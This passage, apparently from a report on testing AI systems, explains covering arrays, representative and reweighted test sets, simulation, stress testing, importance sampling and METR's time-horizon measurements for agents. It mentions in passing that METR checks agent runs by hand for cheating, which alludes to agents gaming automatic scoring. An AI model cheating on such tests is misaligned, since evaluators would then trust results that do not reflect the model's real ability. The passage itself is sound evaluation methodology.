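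A covering array is a small test set with full *t*-way coverage. Fifteen tests can include all 702 pairs of levels for thirteen three-level factors. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep-learning systems, states the assumption that justifies using so few tests, which is that most failures come from interactions among only a few factors. Studies of conventional software support this, but a faulty program usually fails every time the bad combination occurs, while a machine-learning model may fail only sometimes. The detector in the track test misses distant pedestrians on wet nights 24% of the time, so a single test of that combination would show no miss 76% of the time. The team needs 11 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. Cody and colleagues acknowledge that testing each combination once may not be enough for machine learning.

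Full coverage also doesn't guarantee that the tests can identify the cause of an error. The half-size track design contains all 12 pairs, so it has 100% two-way coverage, but it can't separate the effect of distance from the interaction of light and rain.

The guarantee depends on how testers define the factors. *M³-Test* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about images, distorts both the image and the question. Suppose there are five kinds of image distortion and five kinds of text distortion, each at three strengths. If each pairing of kind and strength counts as one level, there are two factors with 15 levels each, and full two-way coverage takes all 225 combinations. If kind and strength are separate factors, 25 tests are enough, but most three-way combinations of image distortion, image distortion strength and text distortion go untested. Both test sets have "100% pairwise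 coverage". *M³-Test* therefore judges a test set by the failures it exposes among requests that the system handles correctly without distortion.

### Whether uncovered combinations predict errors

Cody and colleagues checked whether a model does worse on combinations missing from its training data. They trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on 10,000 images at each of six rotations. They described each image by four factors, which were the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how much ink it uses, and the image's position on a map of 25 squares that groups similar-looking images. They called an image uncovered if any of its six pairs of factor levels was absent from the upright digits. The table shows five of the six rotations.

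| Rotation | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, covered | Accuracy, uncovered | Uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 96% | 81% | 161 |
| 30° | 75% | 76% | 51% | 375 |
| 45° | 44% | 49% | 18% | 1,683 |
| 60° | 27% | 31% | 10% | 2,126 |
| 90° | 17% | 21% | 9% | 3,152 |

The network did much worse on uncovered images at every angle, but most of its errors were on covered ones. At 45°, it got about 5,600 images wrong, and three quarters of those contained only familiar pairs.

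One reason for the difference is that the true digit was among the factors. A seven that lands in a square of the map where no upright seven fell counts as uncovered, and it isn't surprising that the network misclassifies it. Testers with labelled data can use this rule to build a hard test set. A deployed system has no access to the true digit, so it couldn't use the same rule to raise an alarm.

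The result also depended on including the right factors. When Cody and colleagues left out the map, coverage no longer correlated with error, because rotation hardly changes a digit's ink or loops. Even with the map, the share of pairs in the rotated digits that were missing from the upright digits stayed between 5% and 10% while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. Only the reverse measure, the share of pairs in the upright digits that were missing from the rotated digits, rose steadily as accuracy fell.

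The paper presents these results as refuting *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), which found no correlation between misclassified inputs and coverage. But both findings could be right, because the 2019 paper measured coverage of the activity inside a network, while Cody and colleagues measured coverage of features of the data.

The evidence that broader coverage improves training data is also confounded by other factors. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites earlier work in which a dataset with greater coverage produced a better model. In Cody and colleagues' comparison, a network trained on digits rotated by 0°, 15° and 30° correctly classified about 85% of images at 30°, 45° and 60°, compared with 73% for a network trained only at 15°. But the first network was trained on 12,000 images rather than 9,000, and those images included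 digits at 30°, one of the three test angles.

Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, went beyond digits to six datasets, including wines, rice grains and breast tumours. They compared how much of the training data the correctly classified cases covered with how much the misclassified cases covered. How well the gap anticipated error depended mostly on the dataset. Replacing the original features with learned ones, which move different classes further apart, widened the gap in 10 of 18 comparisons, left it unchanged in 5 and narrowed it in 3, all of them on the rice data.

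These comparisons probably make the learned features look better than they are. Cody and Freeman trained them on all the data, including the labels of the test cases, and reported the best of three methods each time. The measure also depends on the number of cases. A classifier that is 90% accurate gives nine correct answers for every mistake, so the set of mistakes will contain fewer combinations even if errors are random. A fairer comparison would sample equal numbers of correct and incorrect cases.

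A list of uncovered combinations is still useful for deciding what to test next, but it can't replace an error rate for any of them.

### Two testers with different answers

Wiesbrock, who works for a German testing company, objects that combinatorial test sets don't represent actual use. In his example, a developer promises that a classifier will tell cats from dogs 90% of the time in Germany. The classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Two experienced testers each choose 1,000 pictures to test it.

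| Test set | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| German mix | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

The first tester would accept the classifier and the second would reject it, although both sets cover both animals.

Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, compared combinatorial and representative test sets on real models. For an object detector, test sets that covered all pairs, triples or quadruples of labels gave different results from random samples, and stricter coverage requirements made the sets differ more from the training data's mix. For a classifier of pedestrians' attributes, the developer's accuracy figure was about 95.5%, and a uniform selection of combinations gave a clearly different one. Matching the frequency of each label brought the result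 closer to the developer's figure, and modelling the dependencies between labels brought it closer still.

This partly follows from the set-up, because the researchers drew every test set from the training dataset, and a sample with the same mix as a dataset should reproduce that dataset's average. The more informative result is that frequencies they estimated from web statistics and their own experience worked about as well as the dataset's own. The researchers did not check in either experiment whether a modelled mix matches the mix in deployment.

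### Wiesbrock's model of the operational design domain

Wiesbrock adds probabilities to a description of the ODD to make test sets representative. He starts with an ontology, a structured list of the things a system may meet and their properties. For an automatic train, the ontology includes types of line, curves, weather, signals and road crossings. Each property has a few classes, such as "slow" and "fast", and every combination of classes is an abstract test case. The full model gives each abstract test case a probability.

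There are too many of these probabilities to write down by hand, so the modeller states how common each class is on its own (in one example, 10% of lines are urban and 40% carry freight) and describes dependencies in simple terms, such as "the faster the line, the straighter the track". An algorithm combines these into a Bayesian network, a chain of conditional probabilities from which a computer can draw cases. The computer then turns each class into a number, for example by drawing 87 km/h from a "fast" range of 50 to 150 km/h, and a simulator renders the scene.

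The modeller should keep dividing classes until the system is equally likely to fail on any case within a class. Wiesbrock admits that this can hardly be done systematically, but argues that a rough model of the population is better than none. He assumes that several distributions in his railway example are uniform, and he leaves a detailed trial on a concrete AI system for later.

The model leads to an end-of-test criterion, a rule that says in advance how many cases a team must run. Let *p*₀ be the highest acceptable failure rate and *p* the rate the team expects, which Wiesbrock puts at about half of *p*₀. The number of cases is

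*n* ≥ (*z*₁₋α√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *z*₁₋β√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)))² / (*p* − *p*₀)²

Here α is the chance of rejecting a system that is as good as expected, β is the chance of accepting one that fails at the rate *p*₀, and *z* is 1.645 for a 5% chance. If the limit *p*₀ is 5%, the expected failure rate is 2.5%, and α and β are both 5%, the team needs 606 cases drawn from the model and can accept the system if at most 21 fail.

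β matters most to users because it is the chance that a bad system passes. With the loose settings in their earlier example, Wiesbrock and Großmann require 9,326 tests and permit 513 failures when checking a claimed failure rate of 5%, give or take half a percentage point. A system with a true failure rate of 5.5% would pass about half the time.

Strict limits need far more cases. Wiesbrock mentions a train that detects 99.9999% of people on the tracks. With the same 5% chances of error, his formula gives about 32 million cases with a person on the track, so he recommends combining the method with simulation.

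### Reweighting the tests

As Wiesbrock acknowledges, either tester could have reached the right answer by weighting the results by exposure: 3/7 × 85% + 4/7 × 95% = 90.7%. A team can therefore choose tests for coverage and afterwards weight the error in each condition by exposure.

The weighted result is less precise because the first tester has only 100 dogs. Its standard error is 1.6 points, compared with 0.9 for a random sample of 1,000. The tester's 1,000 pictures therefore give about the same precision as 335 random ones.

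A team that knows the mix of conditions in advance can get a more precise estimate than random sampling gives. The best number of cases for condition *i* is proportional to φᵢ√(μᵢ(1 − μᵢ)), where φᵢ is its exposure and μᵢ its failure rate. Wiesbrock and Großmann print this rule without the square root. That version gives exactly the same precision as sampling each condition in proportion to its exposure. If the failure rate is 1% in 90% of use and 20% in the rest, 1,000 cases give a standard error of 0.50 percentage points with either the printed rule or proportional sampling, and 0.41 with the square root.

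To reweight results, the tester needs to know the exposures and have some cases from every condition that occurs in use. A combinatorial set can also distort the mix of cases within a condition. Suppose the classifier recognises 90% of long-snouted dogs and 70% of short-snouted ones, and three quarters of dogs have long snouts. The true accuracy for dogs is 85%, but a combinatorial set with equal numbers of each gives 80%. Weighting by species alone then gives 88.6% overall, and the tester would wrongly reject the classifier. The tester has to weight by snout length as well to correct the estimate.

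Weighting usually can't fix this problem for a covering array. Fifteen tests are too few to estimate error rates for 1.6 million combinations. The tester would have to fit a model that assumes most interactions are absent, and the test may have been meant to find those interactions.

Representative tests also have a weakness. In Wiesbrock's example, a system could meet an average limit on missed people while missing dark-skinned people at twice the permitted rate. He therefore tests each group separately against the limit. This makes his method similar to testing by condition, with the probability model setting the mix of all other factors within each group.

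### Setting conditions in simulation

Simulation lets testers create conditions that are rare, dangerous or expensive to record. The cheapest kind alters existing photographs. ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019, applies 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, snow and fog, at five strengths each to the 50,000 test photographs of the ImageNet collection. Because the object and its label stay the same, any extra errors come from the corruption. However, the benchmark never combines corruptions, so it can't measure interactions between them, such as between fog and motion blur.

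The corruptions also only approximate weather. ImageNet-C adds fog without accounting for distance, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. A later benchmark, 3D Common Corruptions (2022), uses estimated depth to make the fog thicker with distance.

Researchers soon trained models on distortions that resembled those in ImageNet-C. In 2021, Eric Mintun and colleagues built a set of corruptions that looked different, and found that some training methods that had helped on ImageNet-C helped much less on the new set. Rohan Taori and colleagues compared 204 models in 2020 and found that robustness to synthetic changes was a poor predictor of robustness to natural ones, such as newly collected photographs. Low error on synthetic fog is therefore weak evidence about real fog, but a sharp rise in error is still a good reason to collect foggy photographs.

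Rendered scenes give testers more control. 3DB, which Guillaume Leclerc and colleagues released in 2021, takes three-dimensional models of objects and lets the tester vary the camera angle, background, lighting and surface texture. It renders each scene, runs the classifier and records the result with the scene's settings. A tester can rotate a mug through a full circle and map the angles at which the classifier fails, which almost no collection of photographs allows.

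*PASS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to aircraft that use cameras and motion sensors to find their position while landing. The simulator varies time of day, weather, runway appearance and obstructions such as birds, but keeps the flight path, camera settings and runway geometry fixed. So if the position error grows in fog, a difference in the aircraft's motion can't be the cause, as it could be when comparing two real landings.

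The tester can also use the simulator to create a fault without changing the view, for example by altering the stored map of the runway while leaving the rendered runway where it was. This separates errors caused by poor visibility from errors caused by wrong information, which need different remedies.

The published experiments don't yet use the weather controls to measure error. Zhu and colleagues ran two positioning programs on approaches to three airports, over final stretches of 15 to 30 seconds. They ran each combination of program, airport and duration three times, for 72 runs. At 30 seconds, the average final error ranged from 3 metres for one program at Shanghai to 41 metres for the other at Santa Monica. Longer stretches gave larger errors, but they also started further from the runway, so the results can't separate the effect of duration from that of distance. The three repeats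 used identical inputs, so they don't measure variation between flights.

### Searching for failures

Tests are quick to run in a simulator, but a random search still wastes most of them on cases the model handles easily. Adaptive methods use earlier results to choose the next test.

Bayesian optimisation suits searches over a few continuous factors, such as rainfall and the sun's angle. A statistical model fitted to the results so far predicts the error at untested settings and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The next test is run at the setting where the prediction plus a multiple of the uncertainty is highest. Suppose the predicted miss rate is 12% in light rain at dusk, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and 9% in heavy rain at night, with a standard deviation of 6 points. With a multiple of 2, the sums are 16% and 21%, so the next test is run in heavy rain at night.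 The method works best when nearby settings give similar results. Interpolation relies on the same assumption, which is why the Pentagon's guidebook urges caution about it.

Some failures depend on a sequence of events. Adaptive stress testing, which Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced in 2015 to test a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, looks for the most likely sequence that ends in a failure. For the delivery vans, it could work like this:

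1. The team defines a failure, here a collision, and gives a probability to each disturbance that can occur in each half-second, such as a pedestrian speeding up or the detector losing sight of her.
2. The search program picks a disturbance for every half-second until the van hits someone or the run ends.
3. The simulator scores the run by adding up the logarithms of the disturbances' probabilities. If there was no collision, it subtracts 1,000 and the closest distance in metres.
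4. The program updates its choices to favour disturbances that led to high scores, using tree search or reinforcement learning.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has used its budget, then reports the collisions with the highest scores.

Suppose the van hits a pedestrian in two runs. In the first, which scores −20, the pedestrian sprints into the road. In the second, which scores −12, the pedestrian hesitates halfway across. The second sequence is e⁸, or about 3,000, times as likely, so engineers should look at it first. A run of likely events in which the van passes 2 metres from the pedestrian might score −5 − 1,000 − 2 = −1,007. The distance term makes this score higher than if the van had passed at 10 metres, so the search can move towards a collision before finding one.

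The program chooses disturbances to cause collisions, so 400 collisions in 1,000 runs doesn't mean a 40% collision rate in use. The probability of the most likely collision sequence isn't that rate either, because many other sequences may also end in a collision. A search that finds no collision doesn't prove the system is safe, because a different program, a larger budget or other disturbances might still find one.

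### Estimating how often a rare failure occurs

Importance sampling lets testers concentrate on dangerous cases and still estimate how often failures occur in use. They draw cases from a distribution *q* that favours danger, then weight each failure by how much more often its case appeared in the test than it would in real use:

estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *F*ᵢ × *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)

*F*ᵢ is 1 if case *x*ᵢ fails and 0 if it doesn't, and *p* is the distribution of cases in real use. The estimate is right on average if *q* gives a nonzero probability to every case that can occur and fail.

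Suppose one in 1,000 pedestrians the vans meet is wearing dark clothes on a wet road with oncoming headlights. A team simulates 2,000 encounters, half of them under those conditions.

| Condition | Share of use | Share of test | Weight | Failures | Contribution to rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark clothes, wet road, headlights | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 200 of 1,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Everything else | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 |

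The estimate is 200 × 0.002/2,000, or 2 failures per 10,000 encounters, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.7 to 2.3. Random sampling would need more than a million encounters for the same precision.

That interval is misleading if the detector can also fail elsewhere, because importance sampling measures failure rates well only in the conditions the team knew to oversample. Suppose the true failure rate in all other conditions is 1 in 10,000, which brings the overall rate to about 3 in 10,000. The team would have a 90% chance of seeing no failures in its 1,000 other cases, and would then report an interval that excludes the true rate. If it saw one, the large weight on that case would raise the estimate to 12 in 10,000. To be accurate, the team would also need to report that 1,000 cases without a failure rule out only rates above about 30 in 10,000 in those conditions.

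The two methods can work together. A search finds conditions in which the model fails, the team shifts *q* towards them, and importance sampling estimates their contribution. The team should keep enough ordinary cases to catch failures the search missed. It also needs the real exposures, because an error in *p* directly affects the estimate. If dark-clothed pedestrians on such roads are twice as common as *p* implies, the estimate of their contribution is half what it should be.

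### Whether simulated effects match real ones

To learn whether error rates measured in a simulator hold for real cases, testers need results under the same conditions in both settings. In 2021, Leclerc and colleagues photographed real objects arranged to match their rendered scenes, and reported that the classifier was either right on both versions or wrong on both in about 85% of cases. This is encouraging for testers looking for conditions that might cause failures, but the remaining 15% is a large margin when trying to verify a 5% limit on the error rate.

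*Model Validation for Vision Systems via Graphics Simulation* (Veeravasarapu, Hota and colleagues, 2015) compared conditions directly, using older vision methods. Some of these methods detect moving objects by assuming that changes in lighting preserve the order of brightness within a small patch of an image. The table shows how well this assumption held in simulated and real video, with 1 meaning that it held perfectly.

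| Condition | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Fog | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Night | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Edges of shadows | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| Matt surfaces | 0.83 | 0.60 |

The simulator ranked daylight, fog and night correctly, and its values were fairly close, though a random ordering of three conditions would be right one time in six. It was badly wrong about shadow edges, which ranked worst of six kinds of patch in simulation but third best in real video. An engineer relying on the simulation would have tried to fix a problem that hardly existed in real video.

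Their results for a model of colour in bad weather are similar. Fog gave the smallest error and mild haze in sunlight the largest, both in simulation and in real photographs. But the error in rain was about nine times the error in fog when measured in simulation, and only twice as large in real photographs. Veeravasarapu and colleagues conclude that rankings often carry over to the real world while the measured values are biased. The experiments are old and don't test modern neural networks, so they are better evidence that such mismatches happen than of how large they are today.

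More realistic simulated images don't ensure that a model makes the same errors in simulation as it does on real images. Zhu and colleagues score the realism of their runway simulator by checking whether simulated images of, say, a desert airport resemble real desert airports more than other kinds. An image passes if it resembles its intended category more than at least two of the three alternatives, and 90% to 95% of images passed in the five runs they report. If the four categories were ranked at random, half would pass. For coastal airports seen from further away, the pass rate was 49% in four of the five runs, no better than random ranking. When Zhu and colleagues merged coastal with urban airports and left out 61 images of mixed scenes, the average pass rate rose to 98%.

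Even a perfect score would show only that simulated deserts look like deserts. The real images came from an existing dataset and online videos, and their weather and camera settings were often unknown, so they couldn't show whether simulated fog shifts a position estimate as much as real fog does. Zhu and colleagues state that their data can't replace validation on real flights.

A small number of matched real tests can correct a simulator's bias. Suppose a detector misses 24% of pedestrians in 10,000 simulated wet-night scenes. The team stages 100 encounters on a track and recreates each in the simulator, and the detector misses 18 real pedestrians and 25 simulated ones. The corrected estimate is 24 − (25 − 18) = 17%. Its precision depends on how often the paired results agree. If the detector misses 15 pedestrians in both versions, 3 only on the track and 10 only in simulation, the standard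 error is about 3.5 points, compared with 3.8 points from the track results alone. The 10,000 simulated scenes then add little to the precision of the estimate, although they may have shown the team which condition to stage.

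## Conditions that change the error of language models and agents

The pedestrian detector's conditions are mostly physical, and a simulator can set many of them directly. A language model reads and writes text, so its conditions are mostly properties of the text. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, which it uses over many steps. Suppose the delivery company also has an agent that settles refund claims. Its error rate may depend on how much work a claim takes (task length), how much text the agent must consider (context length), the customer's language, the wording of the company's instructions (the prompt), which databases the agent can search, and whether the instructions are clear about the claim.

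The conditions that change the error of language models and agents are harder to list than weather conditions. Testers can divide rain into light and heavy and look up how often each falls, but an instruction can be phrased in endless ways, with no natural order from mild to severe, and nobody records how often customers write ambiguously. Two readers may not even recognize a message as ambiguous, because each thinks the meaning is obvious.

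Agents also create some of their own operating conditions. When an agent makes an early mistake and tries again, the failed attempts lengthen its context. Runs with long contexts may therefore have a high error rate partly because errors made the contexts long. To measure the effect of context length itself, a tester has to set the length before the run starts.

### Which conditions a benchmark varies

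A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. Its score depends on which conditions its designers varied. *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (Matteucci and Neumann, 2026) adapts four classes of factors from a textbook on experiments. The table's last column applies these classes to the refund agent.

| Class | How the study treats it | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
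| Noise | Varies it, then averages over it | Random seed of each run |
| Held-constant | Fixes one level and presumes that it matters little | Operating system |
| Design | Compares a few levels that probably matter | Customer's language |
| Random | Samples from many levels and wants results that hold across them | The individual claim |

The same factor can belong to different classes in different studies. A benchmark that uses one prompt for every question holds wording constant. A company whose staff will each write their own prompts needs to treat wording as a random factor, because it wants an error rate that holds for untested prompts.

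Matteucci and Neumann measure how well a result holds across a random factor as the probability that two repeats of the study, each with *n* new draws of that factor, agree within a chosen tolerance. The typical difference between repeats shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving the tolerance requires about four times as many draws. In a simulated study that ranked methods of preparing data, their procedure stopped after 20 datasets and estimated that 13 were enough for a 95% chance of agreement. A check using 40 datasets estimated that chance at 97.5%.

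A benchmark can rank models consistently across repeated draws of items and still be uninformative. Matteucci and Neumann analysed published results for 45 language models and found that some tasks gave nearly the same ranking however few items the researchers drew. This can happen when most models fail most items and tie for last place. Error estimates also apply only to the pool from which the test items are drawn, so testing a model on a thousand English refund claims doesn't measure its error rate on Polish ones.

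### Task length and the 50% horizon

Task length is the best-documented condition for agents, mainly because of work by METR, a non-profit organisation in California that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the time horizon. The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs for it, not the time the agent takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with its running results, describes the procedure:

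1. Contractors with about five years' experience on average attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length.
2. The agent attempts each task six times, and the result is scored automatically, with human checks for cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of task length, then reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

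The curve can be written as

P(success on a task of length *t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The length at which success is 80% is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*b*), so a flatter curve puts the two readings further apart.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, rounds the first figure to 4 hours 50 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5 had horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to METR results that tdo (2025) posted to the forum LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform*. The newer model's 50% horizon was more than twice as long, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer.

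Two readings determine the whole curve, and *b* is about 0.58 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.81 for GPT-5. A company that tolerates a 5% error rate learns very little from a 50% horizon. Extending the curves to a 95% success rate gives horizons of 1.9 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.7 minutes for GPT-5, which reverses their order. These are extrapolations, and METR doesn't publish horizons at very high success rates. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

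Multiplying the success rates on short tasks does not give the success rate on a long one. The curve for Claude Opus 4.5 gives a success rate of 71% on a one-hour task and 43% on an eight-hour task. If each of the eight hours independently had a 71% chance of success, the rate for the whole task would be only 7%. One likely reason for the difference is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so an agent that gets through the first hour is probably working on one of the easier ones.

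In METR's results, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its success rate of about 50% in that range therefore mostly reflects a mix of tasks it consistently completes and tasks it consistently fails. Some unrecorded condition separates the two kinds, and recognising it would help a user more than knowing the task's length.

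The same pattern limits how much precision repeated runs can add. Suppose a tester runs 30 such tasks six times each, and the agent succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results. Treating the 180 runs as independent gives a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. For a claim about other tasks of this kind, the correct standard error is about 7.8 points, only slightly lower than the 9.1 points from running each task once.

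HiBayES, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, builds this structure into the analysis. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES: A Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling Framework for AI Evaluation Statistics*, treat runs as nested within tasks and tasks within broader groups. A simple model of this kind is

log-odds of success = overall level + effect of the model + effect of the task group + effect of the task

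The program assumes that the task effects come from a common distribution and estimates its spread, which is a form of partial pooling. Luettgau and colleagues designed the framework partly for expensive agent evaluations with fewer than 20 results each. With so few results, the answer depends largely on the assumed distribution, so a cautious tester would check whether another reasonable assumption changes it.

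### How far to trust the horizons

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, notes that averaging only the successful attempts leaves out people who tried and failed. Counting the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than any single horizon.

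Time horizons also depend on how task difficulty rises with the time people need. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take 2 minutes, while difficulty rose almost linearly outside that range. Both models' 80% horizons fall near the upper end of this flat range, where a small change in success rate can change the estimated horizon a lot. The two-minute difference between them is therefore weak evidence that the models differ in reliability.

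Performance is hardest to measure on the longest tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but this was soon too few. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, for which *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence of where it would start to fail. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

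METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November 2026 and added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The article puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

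The update also included tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on them. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results come from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. A model that can complete a week of programming may therefore fail at a shorter task whose answer a program can't check.

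Most of METR's earlier tasks held such conditions constant. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of how the tasks differ from real work: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks punish a mistake. Witkin concludes that the horizons are almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. They can still show how success falls as tasks get longer when everything else is favourable. The refund agent's conditions are less favourable, because its customers may be lying and it can't easily recover a payment sent to the wrong person.

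METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their measured performance dropped substantially when their work was judged as a whole and not just by automatic tests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended its time-horizon measurements to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer. Horizons in these areas grew similarly but from different starting points, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

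The gap between performance on tests and in real use may be large even within software research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares horizons projected from benchmarks with data on how AI is used inside OpenAI and Google, and concludes that the projections greatly overestimate the length of research task an AI can complete. Work inside a company differs from test tasks in many ways, so the comparison can't show which condition causes the gap. It is still a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job an agent can do unsupervised.

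### Predicting failure from what a task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses 18 scales instead of the single scale of length. Its method, ADeLe, rates how much each test item requires abilities such as logical reasoning and knowledge of areas such as natural science. A written rubric defines the levels on each scale, from 0 to 5 or more. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, and the researchers compared the ratings with the answers of 15 language models.

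For each scale, ADeLe fits a curve of success against demand and defines the model's ability as the level of demand at which success is 50%, much as METR does with time. It also trains a predictor for each model, which takes the 18 ratings of a new item and estimates the chance that the model will get it right. Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, reported that the predictors were about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure should be compared with a baseline, because if a model answers 80% of items correctly, always predicting success is right 80% of the time. Stronger evidence is that ADeLe did better than predictors that used the text of the items directly, especially on kinds of task absent from its training data.

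Rating a claim doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so the delivery company could rate each refund claim as it arrives and send the most demanding ones to its staff. It would first have to check the predictions on its own claims, because a rating model that fails to detect a contradiction in a customer's story will rate the claim as easy, and the agent may well miss the same contradiction.

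*EvalTree: Profiling Language Model Weaknesses via Hierarchical Capability Trees* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for weak areas without a list of demands. A language model describes the skill that each test item requires. A program then groups similar descriptions, and repeats this within each group to form a tree that runs from broad skills to narrow ones. It reports the branches where the tested model's success rate is reliably below a threshold.

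The tree helps a tester decide how finely to divide a test set. Suppose a model answers 80% of 1,000 mathematics questions correctly, but only 20 of the 50 that involve counting arrangements. The overall score would not show the 40% success rate on those 50, but scoring every type of question separately would leave too few cases in each. Zeng and colleagues found that their method identified weaknesses more precisely than earlier methods, and that training data aimed at those weaknesses improved models more than data chosen in other ways. As with slices of images, a tester should confirm on new items that a branch is weak.

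### Language, context length and wording

Language is the easiest of these conditions to test because translators can keep the question the same. An early version of *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on one set of exam questions in 13 languages. The best models answered more than 70% correctly in English but around 40% in languages such as Swahili. Poor translations could explain part of the gap, so fluent speakers need to check them.

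Context length is harder to isolate, because longer texts usually contain more distracting material. Developers measure it in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) hid one relevant sentence in texts of different lengths and asked a question that shared almost no words with it. For example, a model might have to infer that someone who lives next to the Semper Opera House has been to Dresden. All 13 models tested could accept at least 128,000 tokens, but at 32,000 tokens 11 of them scored less than half what they did on short texts. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

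Those models may have failed to find the sentence. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation with five models on mathematics, question answering and programming. Performance fell by 14% to 85% as inputs grew longer, even when the models could recite all the relevant information. It also fell when the added text was only blank space, so distraction can't be the whole explanation. Newer models have replaced most of those in both studies, and their losses may be smaller. A company can cheaply repeat the blank-space test on the model it plans to use.

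Scoring methods can exaggerate how much a model's accuracy depends on the way a prompt is written. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports differences of up to 76 percentage points in one model's accuracy when only layout details changed, such as separators and capital letters. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and found that much of the variation came from the scoring. Rigid rules marked correct answers as wrong when a prompt led the model to phrase them differently. The variation shrank substantially when another language model judged the meaning of the answers.

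Prompt wording still has some effect on error rates, and a benchmark with a single prompt can't measure it. If the error rate varies across reasonable prompts with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the standard error for an untested prompt is at least 4 points, however many questions the tester asks. Ten prompts with 100 questions each would be much more informative than one prompt with 1,000 questions.

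Splitting instructions across several messages can reduce a model's performance more than rewording them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi et al., 2025) split complete instructions for six kinds of task into pieces and gave them to fifteen models, either all in one message or one at a time over a conversation. When the pieces arrived together, performance was about 95% of that with the original instructions, so rewording did little harm. When they arrived one at a time, performance was 39% lower on average. The models often guessed at missing details early and then kept relying on those guesses. If customers explain their claims to a refund agent over several short messages, its error rate could therefore be much higher than tests with complete claims suggest.

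These studies mainly vary one condition at a time, so they could miss interactions between conditions. For example, long contexts might increase error far more in Swahili than in English.

### A crossed experiment on harmful conduct

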